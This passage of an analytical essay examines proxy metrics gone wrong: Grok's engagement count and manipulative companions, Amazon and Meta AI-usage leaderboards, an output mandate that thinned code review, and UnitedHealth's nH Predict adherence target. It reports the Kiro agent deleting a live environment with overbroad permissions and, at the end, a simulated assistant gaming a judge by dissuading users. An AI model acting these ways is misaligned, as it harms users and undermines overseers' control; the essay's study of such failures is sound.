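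Nobody outside xAI has shown that this loss of active seconds delayed a safeguard there. The company did impose limits, but mostly after regulators intervened, and some of the strictest apply only in Britain. This could be because xAI was protecting its traffic, or because it dislikes restrictions and accepts them only where it must. A count of seconds also omits the legal costs that the use can bring. SpaceX set aside $530 million for possible legal costs, about a sixth of its AI division's 2025 revenue, which Dagens PS's *Uppgifter om Musks X AI* puts at $3.2 billion.

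### Whether a proxy failed

xAI's website gives its purpose as accelerating "human scientific discovery", and Musk promised an AI that would be "maximally truth-seeking". Dodds, in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, contrasts these aims with the later push for engagement. On this reading, a count of seconds stood in for usefulness and then took its place, which would make Grok a clear case of proxy failure.

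The companions are the strongest evidence for this reading. xAI instructed a character to be jealous and to revive conversations that the user had let drop. Those instructions make sense if the aim is to increase the time users spend. A belief in free expression could explain why xAI permits erotic conversation, but not why it would give these instructions. They are preserved in source code, so this part of the case does not depend on anyone's memory.

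But Musk may have wanted fewer restrictions anyway. xAI marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, long before anyone mentioned active seconds. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*, a former employee told The Verge that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, told the Post that he often showed her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unafraid to offend. She is in a custody dispute with him and is suing xAI, so she has reason to portray him badly. The timing also fits, since the waiver went out before Musk's reported campaign for the metric, and one worker was already seeing Grok comply with requests to undress people that spring.

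The count of active seconds explains the image editor less well than it explains the companions. Asking for an edited photo takes a few seconds, and the result appears as a public post, not as part of a long conversation. Musk's dislike of restrictions, or a general wish for more users, explains the missing limits at least as well as the metric does. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to.

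The metric therefore probably shaped the companions, and may have had little to do with the images. Even the first conclusion relies on two unnamed people's account of how much the metric mattered inside xAI. No published experiment or internal dashboard shows how any of these features affected active seconds. If Musk valued usage for its own sake, the metric measured what he wanted quite accurately but was a poor proxy for what users and the people in the photos needed.

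The companies did not answer the Post's questions. Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixes any bug that users exploit. After the state lawsuits, SpaceX Super Intelligence called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has also sued at least three users. Musk and the company blame people who break the safeguards, whereas the states argue that the safeguards were too weak from the start.

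Unlike the April 2025 version of ChatGPT, Grok was not locally safe. Virginia alleges that xAI, in its published instructions, told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Common Sense Media's testers got sexual and violent language even in the mode meant for children. A tester could have found the image problem before launch by uploading one photo and typing one request.

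## Targets for employees' use of AI at Amazon and Meta

xAI counted the time people spent with its chatbot. Amazon and Meta counted how much their own employees used AI, as a proxy for better or faster work, which is hard to measure in software engineering. Chatbot users seldom know which metrics a company watches. Employees at Amazon and Meta could see the numbers, and some of them believed that their managers were looking too.

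### What the companies counted

Amazon's leaders wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes this as a goal for Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as editing files or running commands. In November 2025, two senior vice presidents made Kiro the recommended tool for Amazon's engineers and ruled out supporting any more outside tools, according to CNA's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*.

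In early 2026 Amazon also began to track employees' token use on internal leaderboards, as The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports. One ranking, called Kirorank, scored staff by their activity on Kiro. Employees had created it themselves, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*

An employee at Meta used company data to build a ranking of employees' AI use called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It covered about 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely estimates in *The Pulse* that this would cost about $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, although Meta probably pays much less.

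A token is a piece of text that a model reads or writes, about four characters long on average. A prompt of one or two sentences uses about 30 tokens. Sixty trillion tokens in a month comes to about 23.5 million per employee per day, or 94 million characters. No employee could type that much, so agents must account for most of it.

Agents use so many tokens because they work in steps, and the model usually rereads the task so far at every step. Suppose an agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 40 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens for later steps to reread. The model reads 1.18 million tokens in total. A developer who asks a short question and gets a 300-token answer uses about 330 tokens. On a token leaderboard, the agent's task counts roughly 3,600 times as much as the question, even if nobody needed the task done.

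The 80% target gives developers a much weaker reason to run unneeded agents than a leaderboard does. A developer can meet the target with one prompt a week, and further use doesn't count toward it. Leaderboards have no upper limit, and anyone who wants to keep their rank has to use more AI whenever their colleagues do.

### How staff inflated the counts

In May 2026, Amazon employees told the Financial Times that some colleagues were running agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. They used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that run on employees' own computers. According to HCAMag's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it*, MeshClaw agents could start code deployments (which put new code into live use), sort email and interact with the messaging app Slack on the employee's behalf. Several employees were alarmed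 by this, including one who said that the tool's "default security posture terrifies me" and would not let it act alone.

A pointless run by an agent with these permissions could change a live system, whereas a pointless question to a chatbot only wastes money. More runs mean more expected mistakes even if each run is as safe as before, just as more long chats meant more harm in the invented chatbot example. HCAMag argues that the padding produced needless deployments and emails, but cites no case. In many padded runs, the agent may only have read documents or written code that staff then threw away.

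Amazon told employees that it would not use token statistics in performance reviews. One employee told the Financial Times that managers looked at them anyway. Another admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated on the leaderboard after management told them they weren't using AI enough. Such cheating is an adversarial Goodhart failure, like the cobra breeding described earlier.

Engineers at Meta similarly told Gergely that the people at the top of the ranking produced wasteful, throwaway work. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage because records of it could help train the company's next coding model. If that guess is right, the token count measured what Meta wanted fairly well.

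The evidence of gaming comes from a small number of mostly anonymous employees. The Financial Times report on MeshClaw relied on three, according to Maruccia's *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*. These employees' accounts establish that some staff inflated their numbers, but nobody has published an estimate of how many tokens were used on pointless tasks.

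### How the companies withdrew the rankings

Claudeonomics went offline two days after The Information reported on it in April 2026. It was "meant to be a fun way" to look at usage, according to a notice on the page. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had publicly defended heavy use, saying his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

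Amazon first restricted its team statistics, which all staff could originally see, to each employee and their manager. It then shut down Kirorank at the end of May. Amazon said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the tool had been created with "good intentions" and asked them not to use AI just for the sake of using it.

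The Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon replaced the ranking with "normalized deployments", a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. This is a better proxy for useful work, since discarded prototypes no longer count. But it could be worse for safety if people game it, because padding a deployment count, unlike padding a token count, requires changing a live system.

In October 2026 Amazon published a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). It calls token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity and warns against turning them into targets. According to the Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*, the criticism also covers rates of AI adoption, the kind of measure behind the 80% target. Amazon's revised guidelines put results for customers ahead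 of how much AI an engineer uses, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

Amazon kept its usage metrics, however. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the memo's claim that they still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". The memo encourages managers to find out why the lightest users avoid AI and whether the heaviest users produce correspondingly more. This is a sensible way to use a proxy, because managers investigate a high count instead of rewarding it.

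Companies also had a reasonable case for pushing employees to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive, although he thought Amazon's reported incentives sounded unhealthy. Shopify, which built a token leaderboard in 2025, told Gergely that it had since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When an employee's spending suddenly spikes, Shopify also cuts off their access until they confirm that the use was deliberate. This has caught agents that had run out of control.

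### The 13-hour interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but this one did not.

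Amazon rejected the claim that AI caused the interruption. It blamed user error, saying a misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and described this as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also stressed that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that the company received no customer inquiries about it. Afterwards Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

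The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since both describe an AI tool acting with permissions that were too broad. Amazon's post does not mention the deletion, and the Financial Times report does not suggest that Kiro got around an access limit. They differ over which part of the event to call the cause. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the excess permissions. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it by hand, but might not have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the figures behind that statement.

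Amazon added the safeguards only after the event, which The Decoder thinks counts against the company's explanation. But peer review is also a natural fix for badly set permissions, so adding it does not favor either account.

Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior employee said that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that the second incident did not affect any service used by AWS customers. It later said that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. Both statements could be true if the incident involved an internal system.

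### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four incidents of the highest severity in one week in early March 2026. In the longest, customers could not check out or see prices and account details for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that a document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions.

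Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that, according to the briefing note, best practices and safeguards for the AI tools were "not yet fully established". Treadwell wrote to staff in similar terms and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. These internal remarks are the best evidence of how prepared Amazon was. It was urging developers to use AI every week before it had settled how they should do so safely.

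Amazon says that the outages were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying cause was that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have, which was unrelated to AI. None of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance. It also denied introducing new approval rules for AI-assisted work, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer to sign off on such changes. According to Amazon, the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

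Amazon's distinction between AI-written code and AI advice matters less for safety than for assigning blame. An engineer who acts on wrong advice can do as much damage as one who ships bad code, and a company that counts only defects in AI-written code would record no AI-related failures that week. But engineers also followed outdated wikis before they had AI tools. To know whether the tool made things worse, Amazon would have to establish whether the engineer would have found the same page without it and, if so, noticed that it was outdated.

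### What would link the target to an outage

No source shows that Amazon's usage target caused any of these outages. Amazon started the token leaderboards in 2026, so they cannot have contributed to the interruption in December 2025. The campaign for Kiro had begun by then, so the usage target could have contributed.

Outages also have many other causes. In October 2025, a bug in Amazon's automation software took down AWS for 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that month and another 16,000 in January, so by March the teams running its systems may have had fewer people or less experience. Those cuts could have caused a rise in incidents after Amazon introduced the target.

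To tell whether the target contributed to a particular outage, investigators would benefit most from a record of why the engineer chose the agent and who granted its permissions. Messages showing that an engineer used Kiro for a risky change to meet the weekly goal, or skipped a review to get through more AI-assisted work, would link the target to the failure. Investigators would also have to ask whether the engineer would have used Kiro for the same change without the goal.

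Amazon could test for a general effect by comparing severe incidents per thousand changes in teams with and without a usage target. It would be best to assign the targets at random, because teams that adopt AI eagerly may differ from others in many ways. The comparison should also count risky actions that come before an accident, such as granting agents broad permissions or deploying a change without a second person's approval. These happen far more often than outages, so an effect would show up sooner. At Meta, one developer told Gergely that careless AI-generated code appeared to have caused some incidents. A similar comparison could test this unconfirmed suspicion.

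### A company that doubled its output

The best data on what happens under such a target come from another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. The mandate targeted output, whereas Amazon's and Meta's measures counted use of AI.

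The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed when the officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with further use.

This supports Amazon's view that usage can be a reasonable proxy for output, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. After adjusting for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two methods that compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet adopted it give an average gain of 14% to 18%, with weak statistical support.

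The study found little sign of gaming. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Merged pull requests are harder to fake than token use, partly because someone has to accept them. He and colleagues caution that these checks do not measure the value of the added code.

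The larger change was in how the company checked its code. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests the company handled before the mandate.

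| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many were merged with no human review. The mandate's metric could not show this because it counted merged pull requests the same whether or not anyone had read them.

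### What merge and revert rates reveal

He et al. report that the merge rate and the revert rate stayed roughly flat. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that become part of the shared code, declined gradually from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

A stable merge rate shows that the company accepted most of the additional work. It is weak evidence that the work was safe, because the people and AI systems that review code also determine the rate. If they approved everything without reading it, the rate would rise to 100%. Human review became less frequent and less thorough over the same period, so an 85% merge rate in 2026 may reflect a lower standard than a 91% rate in 2025.

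The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after the merge. If thinner review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would have had to revert a larger share of changes. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier number, but total pull requests per developer rose more, to 1.8 times. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is fairly good evidence.

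But a revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. Security holes that nobody has found and faults that developers repair with new code don't affect the rate. The rate also counts every revert equally, whether the original change misaligned a button or stopped customers from paying. An agent that deletes an environment directly, as Kiro reportedly did, may never open a pull request, so its action might not appear in either rate.

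The study also doesn't show that the target caused the decline in human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. A company mandate is unlikely to explain that, so writing code faster may be enough on its own to produce more than reviewers can check. At the company, the target at least gave developers a reason to keep producing code when reviewers were already behind.

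Severe failures are rare, so counting them directly would have the same problem as OpenAI's A/B test. Suppose less thorough review raises the number of severe outages from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 pull requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the company would need nearly 800,000 pull requests in each period, about four times as many as in the whole study.

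## A target for following an algorithm in US health insurance

While Amazon and Meta tracked how much their employees used AI, naviHealth, a company that manages care for health insurers, reportedly set its employees a target of following an algorithm's estimates closely. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

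The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. In traditional Medicare in 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, cost about $14,650 on average, while thirty days of nursing and therapy visits at home cost about $1,907. These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

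### What the tool estimates and who decides

nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients in millions of medical records. It looks for people with similar diagnoses, ages, existing conditions and other characteristics, then estimates what kind of care the new patient will need and for how long. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and providers in several states noticed that insurers often stopped paying on the predicted discharge date.

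The company maintains that the tool is only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls it a "data-driven care support tool" that helps patients and care teams plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, work directly with patients and facilities. They can approve coverage but cannot deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the patient's records and decides.

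Even under this division of work, a target for coordinators could affect denials. When a patient reaches the predicted date, the coordinator can approve more days and miss the target, or refer the case to a medical director, who can end coverage. Patients who still need care should keep it if the directors judge each case independently, but a referral will usually end coverage if the directors also defer to the estimate.

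### The reported target

Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, made the target public. Their investigation, summarised in STAT's *UnitedHealth portrayed its algorithm as a beacon for Medicare patients* (2023), found that UnitedHealth had pressed medical staff to end payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm. STAT reported that managers first expected staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

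An earlier STAT article (2023) quoted internal messages from 2021 in which employees complained that people higher up were overruling their attempts to pay for longer stays. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections. The messages are good evidence that some staff tried to correct the estimates and met resistance, but they do not show how often this happened.

The percentages come from STAT's reporting. The Senate staff also mention performance goals that involved "strictly hewing to algorithmic recommendations", but they cite STAT for this, so their report does not independently confirm the target.

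The best-known individual case shows that an insurer can follow the algorithm's estimate almost to the day without UnitedHealth's target. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, had a shattered shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. The algorithm estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17, according to the article reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for Ross and Herman. The Senate staff describe what appears to be the same case and date the admission to June 2019. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, so her case provides little evidence about the effect of UnitedHealth's target.

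### Why agreement is a dangerous target

In a hypothetical example, the tool predicts 17 days for each of five patients. This matches their average need, but only one of them actually needs 17 days.

| Patient | Days needed | Stay if the caseworker follows the patient's need | Stay if everyone leaves on the predicted day | Stay if nobody stays past the predicted day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 17 | 10 |
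| B | 14 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| E | 24 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| Average | 17 | 17 | 17 | 15 |

A caseworker who is free to depart from the estimate can use it to plan and then adjust when a wound heals slowly, so the tool's errors do little harm. If the caseworker must stay within 1% of each prediction, the leeway is 0.17 days, or about four hours. Patients D and E then lose the extra days they need, even though the tool is just as accurate as before.

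The last column is probably the most realistic, since people who recover early usually want to go home. The insurer pays for ten fewer days, all from the two patients who need the longest care.

The target also hides the tool's mistakes. When caseworkers are free to correct the estimate, the gap between predicted and actual stays can be used to measure how often the tool is wrong. If everyone leaves on the predicted day, that gap disappears and the tool looks perfectly accurate in the records. If a company then trained the tool on the stays in the last column, the tool would learn to predict 15 days, and applying that as a new limit would cut the average stay to 13.8 days. This risk is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that naviHealth retrained nH Predict this way.

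The company seems more likely to have applied the target to an average than to each patient. Insurers cover whole days, so a single stay can't come within 1% of an estimate of 16.6 days, because 16 days is 3.6% too short and 17 days is 2.4% too long. The difference matters because an average would let a caseworker give patient E 24 days if patient A left after 10.

But it would still penalise caseworkers for chance. Suppose patients' needs vary around the estimates with a standard deviation of five days. For a caseworker with 20 patients, the average need then has a standard deviation of 5/√20, or 1.1 days. A caseworker who gave every patient exactly the right stay would be within 1% of the predicted average only about one time in eight, and within 3% about one time in three. For a team with 500 patients, the chances rise to about 55% and 98%, so a 3% target for a large team could leave plenty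 of room for individual judgment.

It is reasonable to ask staff to take an estimate seriously, because caseworkers make mistakes too, and some may extend stays out of caution when a patient would do as well at home. The Senate staff acknowledge that some studies found equal or better outcomes in Medicare Advantage despite less use of care after hospital, although those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier. A shorter stay is therefore not always harmful. But measuring agreement with the tool doesn't show whether a caseworker who extended a stay did so wrongly or because they had noticed an infection.

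### Denial rates at three insurers

The Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They obtained previously unpublished figures on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. The table shows the share of admission requests that each insurer initially denied.

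| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
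| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate across all three types of facility rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its overall rate for all care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so a regulator who saw just the overall rate would have missed the increase at these facilities.

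The rise is well documented, but it is weak evidence about the staff target because it concerns decisions about whether a patient may enter a facility, whereas the target concerned how long a patient stayed. However, a company presentation from January 2022 described coordinators using nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

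Some of the increase must also have other causes. Multiplying the rates by the number of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019. About 21,000 of these (40%) were for care at inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. In *Order* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted sworn evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of facility.

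Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing requests was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare also tested a separate model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviewers worked faster with it and denied more requests. The company attributed the increase in denials to reviewers finding evidence that earlier reviews had missed.

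The timing is unclear too. The Senate staff treat 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare, but the company's lawyers say "certain" services began in July 2019. If naviHealth took over gradually, both dates could be right, and a simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret.

To measure the target's effect, investigators would need predicted and actual lengths of stay from before and after it began. They would also need to know how many patients fell, returned to hospital or won more days on appeal.

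### What appeals can show

In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.4 million of about 46 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of these denials, and insurers reversed the vast majority of those appealed. People with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, so the reversals don't show that most denials were mistakes.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal, and 80 of them win. These results alone are consistent with 8% of the denials being wrong, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, or with 80%, if those denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

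Reviewing a sample of denials avoids this problem. The health department's inspector general did this for denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. That figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, but the inspector general identified stays in post-acute facilities as one of the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

An email about a January 2023 meeting at UnitedHealthcare noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for post-acute care. The group discussed using machine learning to flag cases that patients were likely to appeal, and said the aim was to make the correct decision early. But if the company corrected only the flagged cases, the share of appeals that succeed would fall while patients who never appeal would keep receiving wrong denials. In the example above, fixing those 80 cases in advance would leave no successful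 appeals but would not help any of the other 900 patients. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did not establish that the company put this idea into practice.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The main legal test is a proposed class action that the families of two deceased patients filed in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its report on the target. Other patients and families joined later. *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the company systematically denied care using a flawed model. The plaintiffs say that AI replaced "real medical professionals", according to *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, by the law firm AGG.

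Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, entered the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that he was receiving physical therapy in early July, that appeals followed the denial of coverage, and that it did not cover his later care. It denies liability and disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it made its decisions.

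In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The two remaining claims depend on whether they really did, rather than on whether nH Predict was accurate.

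The company then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients, and the court refused. On 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company intended it to achieve, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The documents could show what the company tested before using the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or underlying data, which will make it harder for outsiders to check the tool's accuracy.

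The order also covers records of evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017. Those records could show whether the reported target existed and whether anyone was penalized for missing it. The court ordered their release because they were relevant. It has not found that the company punished staff for departing from the estimate.

In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The company had asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set under regulation. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’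 Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year after the deadline. When the company filed its new answer on 4 September, the court had not certified a class or decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment.

### Changes to the federal rules

Federal rules became stricter while the case was under way. Since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may deny post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare added that an algorithm may "assist" in predicting a length of stay, but that the insurer must base its decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

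An insurer that ended coverage only because a patient had reached day 17 would break this rule. A staff target is harder to police, because a physician can review the individual records and still feel pressure to match the prediction. The Senate staff criticised the agency for not explaining how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing that review. They recommended that each insurer's internal oversight committee adopt rules to prevent such influence.

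The agency also began auditing insurers against the new rules in 2024, with physicians reviewing some denials. That August it proposed collecting denial data for each type of service, which would show a rise like UnitedHealthcare's. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later demanded more records from all three insurers, citing new inspector general reports on denials of post-acute care, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Blumenthal's office.

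## Changing what is measured and who may launch

US regulators limited how insurers may use nH Predict's estimate and proposed collecting more data on denials. Chatbot companies could similarly measure what their metrics leave out, set conditions for a launch, or let someone outside the product team block it. Lawmakers have begun to require some of these steps. There is little published evidence from live chatbots on how well they work, so much of the case for them rests on arithmetic and on experience with social media.

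### Subtracting a measure of appeal

In the earlier calculation, a company chose what to launch using M = B + V, where B is benefit to users and V is appeal from validation or habit. For the mature product, the standard deviation was 0.5 for B and 1 for V, and launching the candidate with the highest M out of ten lowered true value by 0.34.

Suppose the company now has graders score how much each candidate flatters users or pressures them to stay. Their score is W = V + e, where e is random error with a standard deviation of 1, as large as that of V itself. This is a fairly crude measure, with a correlation of about 0.7 with V. The company subtracts it from the metric:

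M − W = B + V − (V + e) = B − e

V cancels out. The standard deviation of the new score is √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12, the same as before, so the winner again leads by 1.72 on average. B accounts for a fifth of that lead, so benefit rises by 0.34 and V does not change. True value therefore rises by 0.34, whereas it fell by 0.34 under the old score.

The corrected score is as poor a guide to benefit as the old one, because four fifths of the winner's lead still comes from something other than benefit. But that part of the lead now comes from grading error, which doesn't affect users, instead of V, which users received along with the product.

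The result depends on what the graders notice. The table shows the winner's average gains under different assumptions.

| Score used to pick the winner | Gain in B | Gain in V | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M alone | 0.34 | 1.38 | −0.34 |
| M minus half of W | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| M minus W | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.34 |
| M minus W, with half the grading error | 0.54 | 0.00 | +0.54 |
| M minus W, if graders mistake half of B for flattery | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
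| M minus W, if graders miss half of V's variance | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

If the error comes from graders reading too few replies, reading four times as many would halve it. The fifth row could apply if graders penalise warmth that helps people.

The last row shows how a team could game the new measure. Suppose V consists of open praise, which graders recognise, and subtler tactics such as leaving out bad news, which they miss. Selection then still favours the subtler tactics, and the gain in true value disappears. If developers then train the model for a low W, candidates will differ less in open praise and perhaps more in the tactics that graders miss, and true value can start falling again. Similarly, when a judge stopped the simulated booking assistant from inventing confirmations, it learned to talk people out of their trips.

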